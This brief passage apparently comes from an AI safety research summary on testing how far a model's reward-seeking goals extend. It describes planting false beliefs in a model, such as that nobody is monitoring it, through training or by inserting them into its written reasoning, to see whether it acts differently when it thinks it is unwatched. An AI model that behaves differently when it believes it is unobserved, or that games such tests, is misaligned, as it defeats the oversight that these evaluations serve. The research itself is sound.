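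A test of how far a model's goal extends needs something like the coin collector's working slot, and the model has to know what the slot does. Unlike a Breakout agent, a language model can be told about the next episode, but it may suspect that the story is part of a test. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that behavioural tests therefore depend on making a model believe something false, for example that nobody is monitoring its actions in a certain setting. The researchers instilled such beliefs through further training. They also suggest a less demanding method, inserting a belief into the model's written reasoning and letting it continue from there, though this would not work well for reasoning that the model never writes down.
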